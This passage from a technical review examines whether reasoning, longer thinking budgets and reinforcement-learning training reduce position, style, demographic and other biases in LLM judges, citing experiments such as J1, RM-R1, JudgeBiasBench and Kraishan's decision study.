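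Position also mattered only when the choice was close. Without a chain of thought, position determined the choice in none of 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of those where a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of those where the two portfolios had equal estimated value. The main estimates leave out the comparisons where one portfolio was better on both measures, so the experiment is closest to judging matters of taste, where a judge has little to check.

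Won and colleagues found the opposite on choices that also have no right answer. They gave models 18 dilemmas about values and counted how often a model's usual answer was the same letter after the two options swapped places. With reasoning enabled, the count fell from 7 dilemmas to 4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. A model with no preference would give the same letter on about 6 of the 18 by chance, so neither model was clearly biased by position before reasoning. The result is too weak to outweigh the economic one, but it is a reason not to generalise from four small models to frontier ones.

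### Other tests with the same weights

Several other experiments switch reasoning on and off in the same model. *Reasoning Is Not Free* did this with Qwen3 and measured accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench. Reasoning again improved accuracy most in maths and code, but on safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the failures, the model's reasoning included considerations irrelevant to the task.

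Prompted reasoning gives mixed results. In the 2026 paper *Judging the Judges*, asking for a chain of thought was the best single strategy on LLMBar for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama, although Zeng and colleagues had found that it made GPT-4 less accurate on the same benchmark. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told judges to leave out their explanations, and most became less consistent. On the harder set, the stability of Qwen3-30B worsened by 52%, but strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed as stable or improved. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that a chain of thought left GPT-4o's average shift after a swap almost unchanged.

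Newer models may have less position bias for reasoning to remove. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested question answering and found that DeepSeek-V3.2 had less position bias with thinking than without. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4, had almost none either way.

Results on demographic cues conflict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant and thinking modes in five frontier models. Thinking made moral verdicts less dependent on demographic details in three models and more dependent in none, whereas Pan and colleagues found that it created many more demographic flips than it removed. The studies differ in their tasks, models and amount of thinking. Even within the moral study, average thinking ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

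### The same training data, with and without traces

The best test of whether better data is what helps is an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who trained four versions of a judge from Qwen2.5-7B. One version first learned to output only the correct verdict. The other three first learned to imitate reasoning traces, each from a different teacher model. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning, which included examples with misleading cues.

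| Start of training | Accuracy before the cue | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 72.9% | 14.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.1% | 14.1% |
| Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.9% | 12.1% |
| Traces from GPT-4o | 72.1% | 10.8% |

The judge trained on GPT-4o's reasoning was slightly less accurate than the one trained only on verdicts, yet the cues flipped fewer of its correct verdicts. Greater accuracy can't explain that difference, so this is some of the best evidence that reasoning itself can reduce bias. But the benefit depends on which model supplies the reasoning, and it almost disappears with Gemini's traces. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that the advantage of using reasoning judges in training also depends on having a stronger judge's reasoning to imitate.

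The comparison is imperfect because the verdict-only judge may have learned to write some reasoning during reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues say only that it behaved more like a direct classifier. Each version also seems to have been trained only once, and another run might give somewhat different figures.

The examples with misleading cues made a bigger difference than the traces. The rate was 10.8% when Zhou and colleagues included these examples, and 20.7% when they left them out but kept GPT-4o's traces and the reinforcement learning. They also trained a direct judge, a scalar reward model, from the same base model, using similar examples and a training objective suited to them. Its rate was 12.2%, close to that of the best reasoning judge, though this figure covers only the nine biases, out of twelve, that apply to such a model.

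### How much reasoning itself can claim

Reasoning is part of the reason that reasoning judges are less biased. With the weights held fixed, it raised Qwen3-4B's average consistency by 2 to 10 points, depending on the cue. Much of that gain probably comes from judging the answers more accurately, since position bias fell most in the category where accuracy rose most. A gain from better accuracy may be enough for someone ranking models on maths or code.

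The evidence that reasoning reduces a cue's influence is weaker. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where accuracy stayed roughly level, reasoning traces lowered the bias sensitivity rate by 0.2 to 3.5 points, while training examples with misleading cues lowered it by about 10 points. In the economic choices, where there was little to check, chain of thought increased position bias. A large difference in bias between a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart should therefore not be attributed to reasoning alone, especially on questions of taste.

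## Does thinking for longer reduce bias further?

Jayarao and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B gave more consistent verdicts with thinking on than with it off. Thinking for longer might help further. Many reasoning models let developers set an effort level or cap the tokens in the reasoning trace.

Researchers have used two methods to study whether the length of a model's thinking affects its bias. Some set no limit on thinking and check whether longer traces end in more biased answers. This can reveal a correlation, but something else may have caused both the length and the bias. Others vary the amount of thinking and check whether the bias changes. Most of these studies tested models on estimates, quiz questions or business decisions, and only a few tested judges.

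### Longer traces can be more biased or less

Wang (2026), in *More Thinking, More Bias*, found that position bias in multiple-choice answers grew with the length of the reasoning trace in 12 of 13 configurations, although the full DeepSeek-R1 had little position bias overall. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, studied a different bias by having models estimate quantities. In most models, longer traces ended in less biased answers.

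The quantities were ones that nobody knows exactly, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Another version of the prompt swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the "good" side half the time. If $p$ is the share of estimates on the good side, then

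$$\text{bias} = 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for a model that always lands on the good side. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.8 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

Betley and colleagues sorted each model's answers into five equal groups by the length of the reasoning trace. Most models showed less bias in the groups with longer traces, but the Qwen models and Gemini 2.5 did not. In Claude Opus 4.7, the pattern held within eight of the nine questions, so it wasn't just because some questions take more thought than others.

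Another possible explanation is the first estimate in the trace. Most models thought for longer and tried more numbers when their first estimate fell on the bad side. The first estimate also helped predict the last. Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort ended on the good side 92% of the time if it started there, and 48% of the time if it started on the bad side.

Those two figures are enough to produce a misleading correlation. Suppose that every trace with a good start was short, every trace with a bad start was long, and length itself had no effect. The short traces would have a bias of $2(0.92 - 0.5) = 0.84$ and the long ones a bias of $2(0.48 - 0.5) = -0.04$, so longer thinking would seem to remove the bias.

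Within individual traces, however, the last estimate was more biased than the first in every model. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to revise its estimates upwards when a high number helped the good cause and downwards when a low number did. The gap between its median estimates in the two versions grew from 8% of the threshold at the first estimate to 24% at the last.

In some other models that gap stayed the same or shrank, but the bias still grew because the estimates became less scattered. As an invented example, suppose a model's estimates centre on a value 10% above the threshold. About 58% of them exceed the threshold if their standard deviation is 50% of the threshold, but about 84% do if it falls to 10%. The same small shift therefore decides many more answers. Similarly, in the predictions that Pan and colleagues studied, thinking turned small differences into firm disagreements.

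With an LLM judge, the confound could easily have the opposite effect. Close pairs probably take longer to judge, and the order of the answers affects verdicts most on close pairs. Suppose a judge writes 200 tokens on easy pairs and 2,000 on close ones, and some of its verdicts flip when the answers are swapped. If reasoning cuts the flip rate from 5% to 2% on easy pairs and from 40% to 30% on close ones, it reduces bias on both, yet verdicts with long reasoning still flip 15 times as often as those with short reasoning. Controlling for accuracy, as Wang does, removes only part of this problem, because a question can be hard for a model even when it answers correctly.

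### Overthinking may be a symptom

Overthinking is when a model keeps reconsidering a problem it has already solved. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to a guess the model makes as soon as it reads the question. If its later reasoning contradicts the guess, the model tends to go over the problem again. In two of their examples, the model reached the correct answer early and then used many more tokens reconsidering it. They removed the question partway through the reasoning and, in a separate experiment, planted a guess, and they concluded that the guess causes the extra reflection.

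Dang and colleagues tested reasoning tasks, not judging, and used "internal bias" to mean a hasty guess, whatever prompted it. But an irrelevant cue could well prompt such a guess in a judge. If a judge is biased towards the first answer, it may reason for longest on pairs where the evidence favours the second. The long trace would then be a result of the bias, and cutting it short might leave the judge with its initial guess.

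Overthinking also goes with social bias. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *BIASTRACE*, had two Qwen3 models answer questions about people from different social groups, where the options were two people and "unknown". An LLM judge then labelled each trace for several behaviours, such as making unsupported assumptions about a group. It counted a trace as overthinking if the model showed excessive doubt or returned to the same options more than three times. (A long trace that moves steadily towards an answer would not count.)

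Of all these behaviours, overthinking was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer that matched a stereotype, even after the researchers controlled for question type, prompt, social category and model. Such answers made up only 0.72% of the total. The link is also a correlation, and a question that pushes the model towards a stereotype could cause both the wavering and the wrong answer. When Ramineni and colleagues raised another model, GPT-OSS-120B, from low to medium effort, a smaller share of its errors on ambiguous questions matched stereotypes. So overthinking can predict bias even where more effort seems to reduce it.

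Some extra thinking goes into defending an answer the model has already reached. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a trace in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", though 2005 was wrong. On a set of short factual questions, the model's wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The paper takes this as a sign of confirmation bias.

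Part of that shift may simply reflect the longer trace. If the answer appears after the same number of tokens but the trace becomes 2.7 times as long, the answer's relative position falls from 45.7% to about 17%. Still, at high effort the model typically wrote more than four-fifths of its trace after first naming the wrong answer. A judge that names a winner early and spends the rest of its trace supporting that choice would gain little from thinking for longer.

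A longer trace also gives irrelevant details more chances to interfere. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that accuracy fell on several tasks as models used more tokens, according to Techzine's *Thinking too long makes AI models dumber*. They saw the effect in leading models from several companies, and Claude was sensitive to irrelevant information. If judges behave the same way, distraction bias should grow as they think longer. But an irrelevant sentence changed fewer of Qwen3-4B's verdicts with thinking on than off, so any harm may start only with traces longer than that judge wrote.

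### What happens when researchers raise the budget

Raising the thinking budget on a fixed set of questions separates the effect of longer thinking from that of question difficulty. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did this with 30 descriptions of managerial decisions, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of six human biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Seven models from four families chose an option on a numbered scale. The reasoning models had thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and every model answered each prompt ten times at each setting.

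These were decisions and not verdicts on answers, but the measure resembles adding a cue to a judge's prompt. Let $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ be the model's average choice on the neutral and altered versions, and let $n$ be the number of options. The bias score is

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model moved in the direction that people do. The size of the bias is $|s|$.

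Reasoning models were no less biased than the matched comparisons, which were non-reasoning relatives or, for GPT-5.1, the same model with thinking off. Their average $|s|$ was 0.031 higher (95% CI −0.010 to 0.074), a difference that could be due to chance (p = .157). The interval suggests that reasoning reduces average bias on these items by at most about 0.010, which is small compared with the comparison models' scores of 0.24 to 0.29 in the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

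One weakness is that $|s|$ can't be negative. With ten answers per version, even an unbiased model would score above zero by chance, and a model whose answers vary more would look more biased.

The ceilings also changed the amount of thinking much less than their sizes suggest. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens each model used.

| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
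|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 accepts only an effort level, not a token ceiling, and all three ceilings above 0 led to the same amount of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 can't turn thinking off, so Kraishan excluded their results at a ceiling of 0. Neither model followed the other ceilings either, and 79% of R1's responses exceeded the 1,024-token limit. *TimeStampEval* (2025) also found that budgets had little effect in a text-search task, where Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000. A study that reports only the requested budget may therefore have compared nearly identical amounts of thinking.

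Kraishan avoided that mistake by relating bias to the tokens each model actually used, and no model's bias fell reliably as its token use increased. The best evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, because its token use rose with the ceiling. Its $|s|$ changed by 0.003 with each doubling of tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's bias rose, but its token use ranged only from about 0 to 225, so the result amounts to a comparison of thinking off with thinking on. For R1 and Qwen3, the ceiling had so little effect on token use that the analysis is again close to a correlation.

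More thinking did seem to change the direction of some answers. Models moved in the human direction only on anchoring, with an average score of 0.163. On framing, where the same choice is presented as a gain or a loss, they moved against it (−0.336). As Claude and GPT-5.1 used more tokens, their overall scores moved further from the human direction. The models may have been overcorrecting for biases they recognised, which would still leave their answers dependent on something irrelevant, much as a judge's score is when it marks down an answer for including a citation.

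The results for individual biases are weak because each rests on five items. Even if all five move the same way, a two-sided sign test gives

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

so a perfectly consistent effect misses the usual 0.05 threshold. This happened when Kraishan told models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, by 0.015 on average. No amount of extra thinking reliably reduced it, but an effect that small would also have been hard to detect.

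Betley and colleagues did find that Claude models were less biased at higher effort settings, both in the donation bets and when they had to choose at random between two leisure activities. The researchers chose the effort setting, so the first estimate can't explain this result, though it can explain the correlation with length. Neither task involved judging, however. The results differ from Kraishan's, possibly because the bet is an obvious attempt to influence the answer, and most models recognised it as one, while a change of framing is easier to miss.

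Some models may have little bias left to reduce. Won and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on their 18 value dilemmas at five effort levels. At every level, it favoured the same letter in both orders on at most one dilemma. Even at the highest setting, the model reasoned on only 157 of 720 prompts. The test therefore can't show how longer thinking would affect a model that starts with a strong position bias.

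### Larger budgets for judges

Studies that vary the thinking budget of judges mostly measure accuracy rather than bias. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports that longer token limits made judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters more accurate on RewardBench. But the limits cut off unfinished traces, so part of the gain may come from letting the judges finish. A judge trained to reason briefly might do better with 500 tokens than one whose 1,000-token trace is cut off halfway.

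Other results depend heavily on the judge and the task. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested two judges on whether a proof should pass. *SLMJury* (2026) gave small judges budgets from 10 to 8,192 tokens. Its tasks included maths word problems (GSM8K and GSM-Plus) and identifying what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). The table shows agreement with the reference grades for the proofs and accuracy for the other tasks.

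| Judge | Task | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Proofs | 72% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proofs | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | WinoGrande | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 96.1% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM-Plus | 96.0% | 85.5% |

Gemini used about 2,400 reasoning tokens at its default setting and 10,400 at its high setting, which raised the cost from $7.07 to $28.61. The extra thinking changed ten of its 200 verdicts, but the changes cancelled out, so agreement was the same at both settings.

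The maths results for Qwen2.5-3B come closest to showing a new bias. With the largest budget, its errors clustered on solutions with partly correct steps and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the student's working, found the steps plausible and accepted the conclusion. With only 10 tokens, it had no room to follow the working. A more capable judge might have spotted the wrong step, so this is partly a judgment error, but the extra thinking also made the judge more dependent on the text it was grading.

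Direct tests of bias are rarer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a form of position bias that can affect even pointwise judges. These judges often choose a score from a list of descriptions, and the order of the list can influence their choice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues showed judges five score descriptions in ten different orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When GPT-OSS-20B graded stories, it chose the first position 26.4% of the time.

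To measure the bias at different effort levels, Xu and colleagues compared the number of times $O_j$ that the judge chose place $j$ with the number $E$ expected from an unbiased judge:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{(O_j - E)^2}{E}$$

For GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, the test statistic was 151 at low reasoning effort, 43 at medium and 58 at high. A value above 9.49 would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so the bias remained clear at every level.

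Xu and colleagues describe this as a fall followed by a rise. With 5,760 verdicts at each level, however, chance could easily produce the rise from 43 to 58, but the fall from 151 to 43 is far too large to be chance if the verdicts are independent. It is safer to conclude that medium effort helped this judge and high effort added nothing. The result covers one model on one dataset, and more effort did not reliably bring scores closer to human ratings.

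The standard prompt already required judges to write feedback before giving a score. Also asking them to check the answer step by step weakened their preference for particular places in the list by only 8% across six judges.

More reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), two proprietary judges graded answers to IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Higher effort made the judges slightly more accurate, but their self-preference stayed as strong or grew. A strong judge may be lenient partly because its own mistakes are subtler than other models' and so harder to catch. In comparisons between models of similar ability, which help account for this, self-preference sometimes weakened but never disappeared.

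## Are judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason less biased?

Letting a judge reason at greater length has not reliably made it less biased, but training it to reason, as in J1 and RM-R1, might change how it uses the extra reasoning. How much this training reduces a particular bias depends largely on whether the training data and reward penalize it.

### How the training works

Many of these judges learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. For J1, the judge built by Whitehouse and colleagues, it works as follows:

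1. The developers collect pairs of answers with a known winner. J1 used 17,000 chat questions and 5,000 maths problems. The losing chat answer responds to an altered version of the question, and the losing maths answer reaches the wrong result.
2. The judge reads a pair and writes several reasoning traces, each ending in a verdict. J1 wrote five.
3. Each trace earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.
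4. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model's weights, making above-average traces more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage of trace $i$, which is its reward $r_i$ relative to the rewards of all $G$ traces for that prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

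If three of five traces reach the right verdict, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The right traces get an advantage of 0.82 and the wrong ones −1.22. If only one trace is right, its advantage is 2. If all five earn the same reward, the judge learns nothing from the pair. The algorithm also limits the size of each update, and usually penalizes the judge for drifting far from its starting model.

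Training assigns a single advantage to the whole reasoning trace. A judge that praises a fake citation but happens to reach the right verdict gets as much credit as one that checks the facts, so it can learn to rely on any cue that predicts the label. Chen and colleagues found such a cue in the data they had planned to use for RM-R1. In about 30% of a large preference dataset, a stray formatting marker consistently appeared in the rejected answers but not in the accepted ones, so they removed that part of the data.

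The labels may also be biased. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded its judge for matching GPT-4's scores. Saito and colleagues had found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than humans did, so this reward could teach the judge the same preference.

### A reward for being right in both orders

A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time if the better answer is equally likely to come first or second. Its ordinary reward therefore averages 0.5, the same as for a judge that guesses. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, given only if the judge is right in both orders.

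| Judge | Chance of being right, better answer first | Chance of being right, better answer second | Average single-order reward | Average both-orders reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guesses independently each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fairly accurate, favours the first answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fairly accurate, no position bias | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

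If $a$ is the judge's average accuracy and $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy between the two orders, the expected both-orders reward is

$$\left(a + \frac{\delta}{2}\right)\left(a - \frac{\delta}{2}\right) = a^2 - \frac{\delta^2}{4}$$

The judge can increase its reward by becoming more accurate or by reducing $\delta$. Under the single-order reward, reducing $\delta$ increases the reward only if accuracy also rises.

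The main 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter judges appear to have been trained on both orders, but with the ordinary reward, judging by the scores that recur across the J1 paper's tables. Only one 8B version used the both-orders reward, which makes it possible to see what that reward added. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies in the two orders and $c$ is the share of pairs right in both, then $a_1 + a_2 - 2c$ is the share right in exactly one order.

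| 8B judge | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before training | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| J1, one random order per pair | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| J1, both orders, ordinary reward | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| J1, both orders, both-orders reward | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

Training with the ordinary reward made the judge more accurate. It judged about nine more pairs in 100 correctly in both orders, and its verdict depended on the order in about nine fewer. Showing it both orders of each pair added almost nothing to these gains.

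The both-orders reward cut the share of pairs right in only one order by another 10.6 points, but more of those pairs ended up wrong in both orders than right in both. Average accuracy went from 58.8% to 58.3%, so greater accuracy can't explain why the judge became much less sensitive to order. Reasoning can't explain it either, because both versions wrote traces.

On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, the benefit is doubtful. The both-orders reward cut the share of flipped verdicts from 27.7% to 26.0%, a difference of six pairs. With the ordinary reward, the judge scored 63.1% in one order and 51.4% in the other. With the both-orders reward, it scored 52.3% and 64.6% in the same two orders. A gap like this can arise if the judge favours one position and the better answers are unevenly split between the two, so the judge's preference seems to have switched positions rather than disappeared.

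Another J1 experiment suggests how much such figures vary by chance. Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. In the GRPO formula, rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. So unless many traces ended without a verdict, this version was almost a repeat of the original. Yet its JudgeBench score rose from 42.0% to 44.9%, and its score on FollowBenchEval (205 pairs) fell from 48.3% to 42.0%. The both-orders reward raised the JudgeBench score to 45.4%, only 0.5 points above the near-repeat.

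The training method also matters. EvalPlanner was trained on the same 22,000 pairs as J1, but with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one of two written traces over the other. On PPE Correctness, the 8B version changed its verdict on 25.7% of pairs when the order was swapped, less often than either J1 version trained on both orders. But it was also less accurate, at about 53%, and was right in both orders on only 37.3% of pairs.

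### Scoring one answer at a time

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise J1, which avoids position bias altogether. They had only pairwise labels, so they rewarded it when it gave the better answer the higher score. But it can give two answers the same score. The 8B version gave tied scores on 9.4% of PPE Correctness pairs and 8.0% of JudgeBench pairs, and the 70B version did so on 13.7% and 16.6%.

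The paper concludes that pointwise J1 beats pairwise J1, since the 8B version got 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs right, compared with 43.9% for the best pairwise version. But the pairwise judge has to be right twice to get credit for a pair. It would score 25% by guessing, while a pointwise judge that guessed and never tied would score 50%.

A fairer comparison uses the pairwise judge's average accuracy over the two orders and counts each pointwise tie as half right. The pointwise 8B judge then scores 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise versions. The 70B judges are also close, at 71.9% for pointwise and 72.6% for pairwise. Pointwise scoring removes position bias, but pointwise judges are wrong about as often as pairwise ones.

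Ties are a bigger problem with human preferences, where the difference between two answers may be small. On PPE's human-preference pairs, the pointwise 70B judge scored 50.6% with one score per answer, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise judge. The pointwise judge reached 65.1% when it averaged 32 scores per answer. The J1 paper has no separate test of length bias.

### Do these judges still prefer elaborate answers?

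RM-Bench tests for style and length preferences better than overall accuracy does. Its answers range from plain to elaborate. The better answer is the more elaborate one in easy pairs and the plainer one in hard pairs, so a judge that favours elaborate answers will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

Chen and colleagues report both scores for RM-R1 and many other judges. The earlier model of sensitivity and push can roughly separate skill from style bias. If $\ell_E$ and $\ell_H$ are the log-odds of a right verdict on easy and hard pairs, then

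$$\text{preference for the better answer} = \frac{\ell_E + \ell_H}{2}, \qquad \text{push towards elaborate style} = \frac{\ell_E - \ell_H}{2}$$

| Judge | Easy | Hard | Preference for the better answer | Push towards elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B (scalar) | 91.8% | 44.8% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B (scalar) | 89.0% | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 83.4% | 58.7% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
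| Gemini 1.5 Pro (prompted) | 83.1% | 64.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (prompted) | 74.7% | 54.1% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| JudgeLRM | 73.2% | 54.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5 | 79.2% | 59.7% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| RM-R1-32B, from Qwen2.5 | 86.3% | 70.4% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RM-R1-7B, from an R1-distilled model | 75.9% | 68.1% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| RM-R1-32B, from an R1-distilled model | 89.5% | 76.7% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

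These estimates are crude because each accuracy figure averages over pairs of varying difficulty, but the scalar judges clearly have the strongest style bias. INF-ORM does worse than chance on the hard pairs, despite its excellent score on the easy ones.

The RM-R1 judges do much better on the hard pairs, but most of them have about the same push as ordinary prompted models. The 7B judge that started from an R1-distilled model is an exception, with a push of only 0.2. The 32B versions do better on these pairs mainly because they are better at recognizing the stronger answer.

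A judge can score well on the hard pairs and still have a style bias. SOLAR-10.7B, an older chat model, scores 69.4% on the hard pairs, slightly above the 68.8% of the 14B version of RM-R1 built from Qwen2.5, but only 57.5% on the easy pairs. It seems to prefer plain answers, which helps when the worse answer is the elaborate one.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the 32B judge on the same data to output only the verdict. It scored 75.4% on RM-Bench overall, compared with 79.1% for RM-R1. When they trained both kinds of judge on about 9,000 examples without reinforcement learning, the verdict-only judge scored 74.8% and the reasoning judge scored 76.3%. Reasoning seems to help, but the paper doesn't break these results down into easy and hard pairs, so we can't tell whether reasoning reduced the style bias or only made the judge more accurate.

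Some of RM-R1's advantage over other judges on the hard scores may also come from some of its training data rather than from its reasoning. Of its roughly 72,000 training pairs, 8,504 came from the OffsetBias project, which designs wrong answers to look attractive. Chen and colleagues label these pairs as length-bias data.

RM-R1's initial distillation stage may also have helped it prioritize accuracy, as one example in the paper suggests. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote criteria about relevance, coverage and clarity, then chose an answer that listed 11 symptoms, some of them wrong. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight and chose the shorter, more accurate list. Both judges wrote a rubric before deciding, so writing one was not enough to ensure the more accurate choice. This is a single selected example, so it can't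 show how often distillation makes this difference.

### What the other projects measured

JudgeLRM did test for position bias. It reports that its judge contradicted itself less often when the order of the answers was swapped than either its untrained base model or JudgeLM-7B, an older judge trained by imitation. The judge also leaned less towards the first answer and about as much towards the second. The comparison doesn't include a judge trained from the same base model by imitation, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The accuracy tests did include such a judge, which agreed with human labels on 73.6% of pairs, compared with 78.3% for JudgeLRM-7B.

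To test whether longer reasoning traces would help, the same project's developers added a small reward for traces over 120 tokens. Agreement with the human labels did not change, and the judge's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false positives, fell.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which writes its own principles and critiques the answers before scoring them. It can repeat this many times and combine the results by voting. In the J1 paper's comparison, 32 votes guided by a second model raised its accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.8% to 63.2%. This gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model became less biased.

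The J1 paper reports only overall RM-Bench scores for EvalPlanner and J1. J1-8B improved from 54.0% to 73.4%, and EvalPlanner-8B reached 68.1%. A Llama model of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but not trained as a judge, reached 69.3%, so general reasoning skill may be enough for most of J1's gain. Overall scores are also a poor measure of style bias, because a judge that favours elaborate answers does better on the easy pairs, which offsets some of its losses on the hard ones.

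### Twelve biases and eighteen judges

JudgeBiasBench tests many more biases, but Zhou and colleagues did not include J1, RM-R1 or JudgeLRM. They tested 11 generative judges, which write their verdicts as text, and 7 scalar ones. The table gives the judges' bias sensitivity rates (the share of correct verdicts that a cue changed to incorrect ones).

| Judges | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% |
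| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 12.3% |
| Kimi-K2 (non-reasoning) | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% |
| Four models fine-tuned as judges | 23.9% to 42.4% |
| Seven scalar judges (nine biases only) | 11.4% to 26.6% |

The four fine-tuned judges did poorly, so training a model to judge doesn't necessarily make it less biased. However, these models are small, and most are older than the general models at the top of the table. The two best scalar judges, at 11.4%, match the reasoning models without writing anything, but the scalar figures leave out biases from position, claimed majorities and superficial reflection.

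Counting changes in both directions makes reasoning look less helpful. After the cues, 444 of R1's correct verdicts turned wrong and 222 of its wrong verdicts turned right, a net loss of 222 out of 4,504. Kimi-K2 lost 437 correct verdicts but gained 340, a net loss of 97. Much of Kimi-K2's bias sensitivity rate may therefore reflect unstable verdicts rather than a pull towards the cue. But biases in opposite directions can cancel out in the net figure, so the smaller net loss doesn't prove that Kimi-K2 is less biased than R1.

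### Training directly against the bias

In the earlier comparison of reasoning traces, adding examples with misleading cues reduced bias in Zhou and colleagues' judge more than the traces did. The researchers had GPT-4o write plausible wrong answers with a cue, such as a confident tone or an invented reference. For position bias they changed the order of the answers instead, and for claimed majorities they changed the prompt. GPT-4o also checked that the better answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new examples. The reasoning judge was trained on one of these examples for every four ordinary ones.

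The table compares this judge with the scalar judge built from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns give accuracy on general benchmarks.

| Judge | Accuracy before cue | Accuracy after cue | Bias sensitivity rate | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning judge, no bias pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% |
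| Reasoning judge, with bias pairs | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% |
| Scalar judge, no bias pairs | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% | 87.4% | 62.3% |
| Scalar judge, with bias pairs | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 90.6% | 58.3% |

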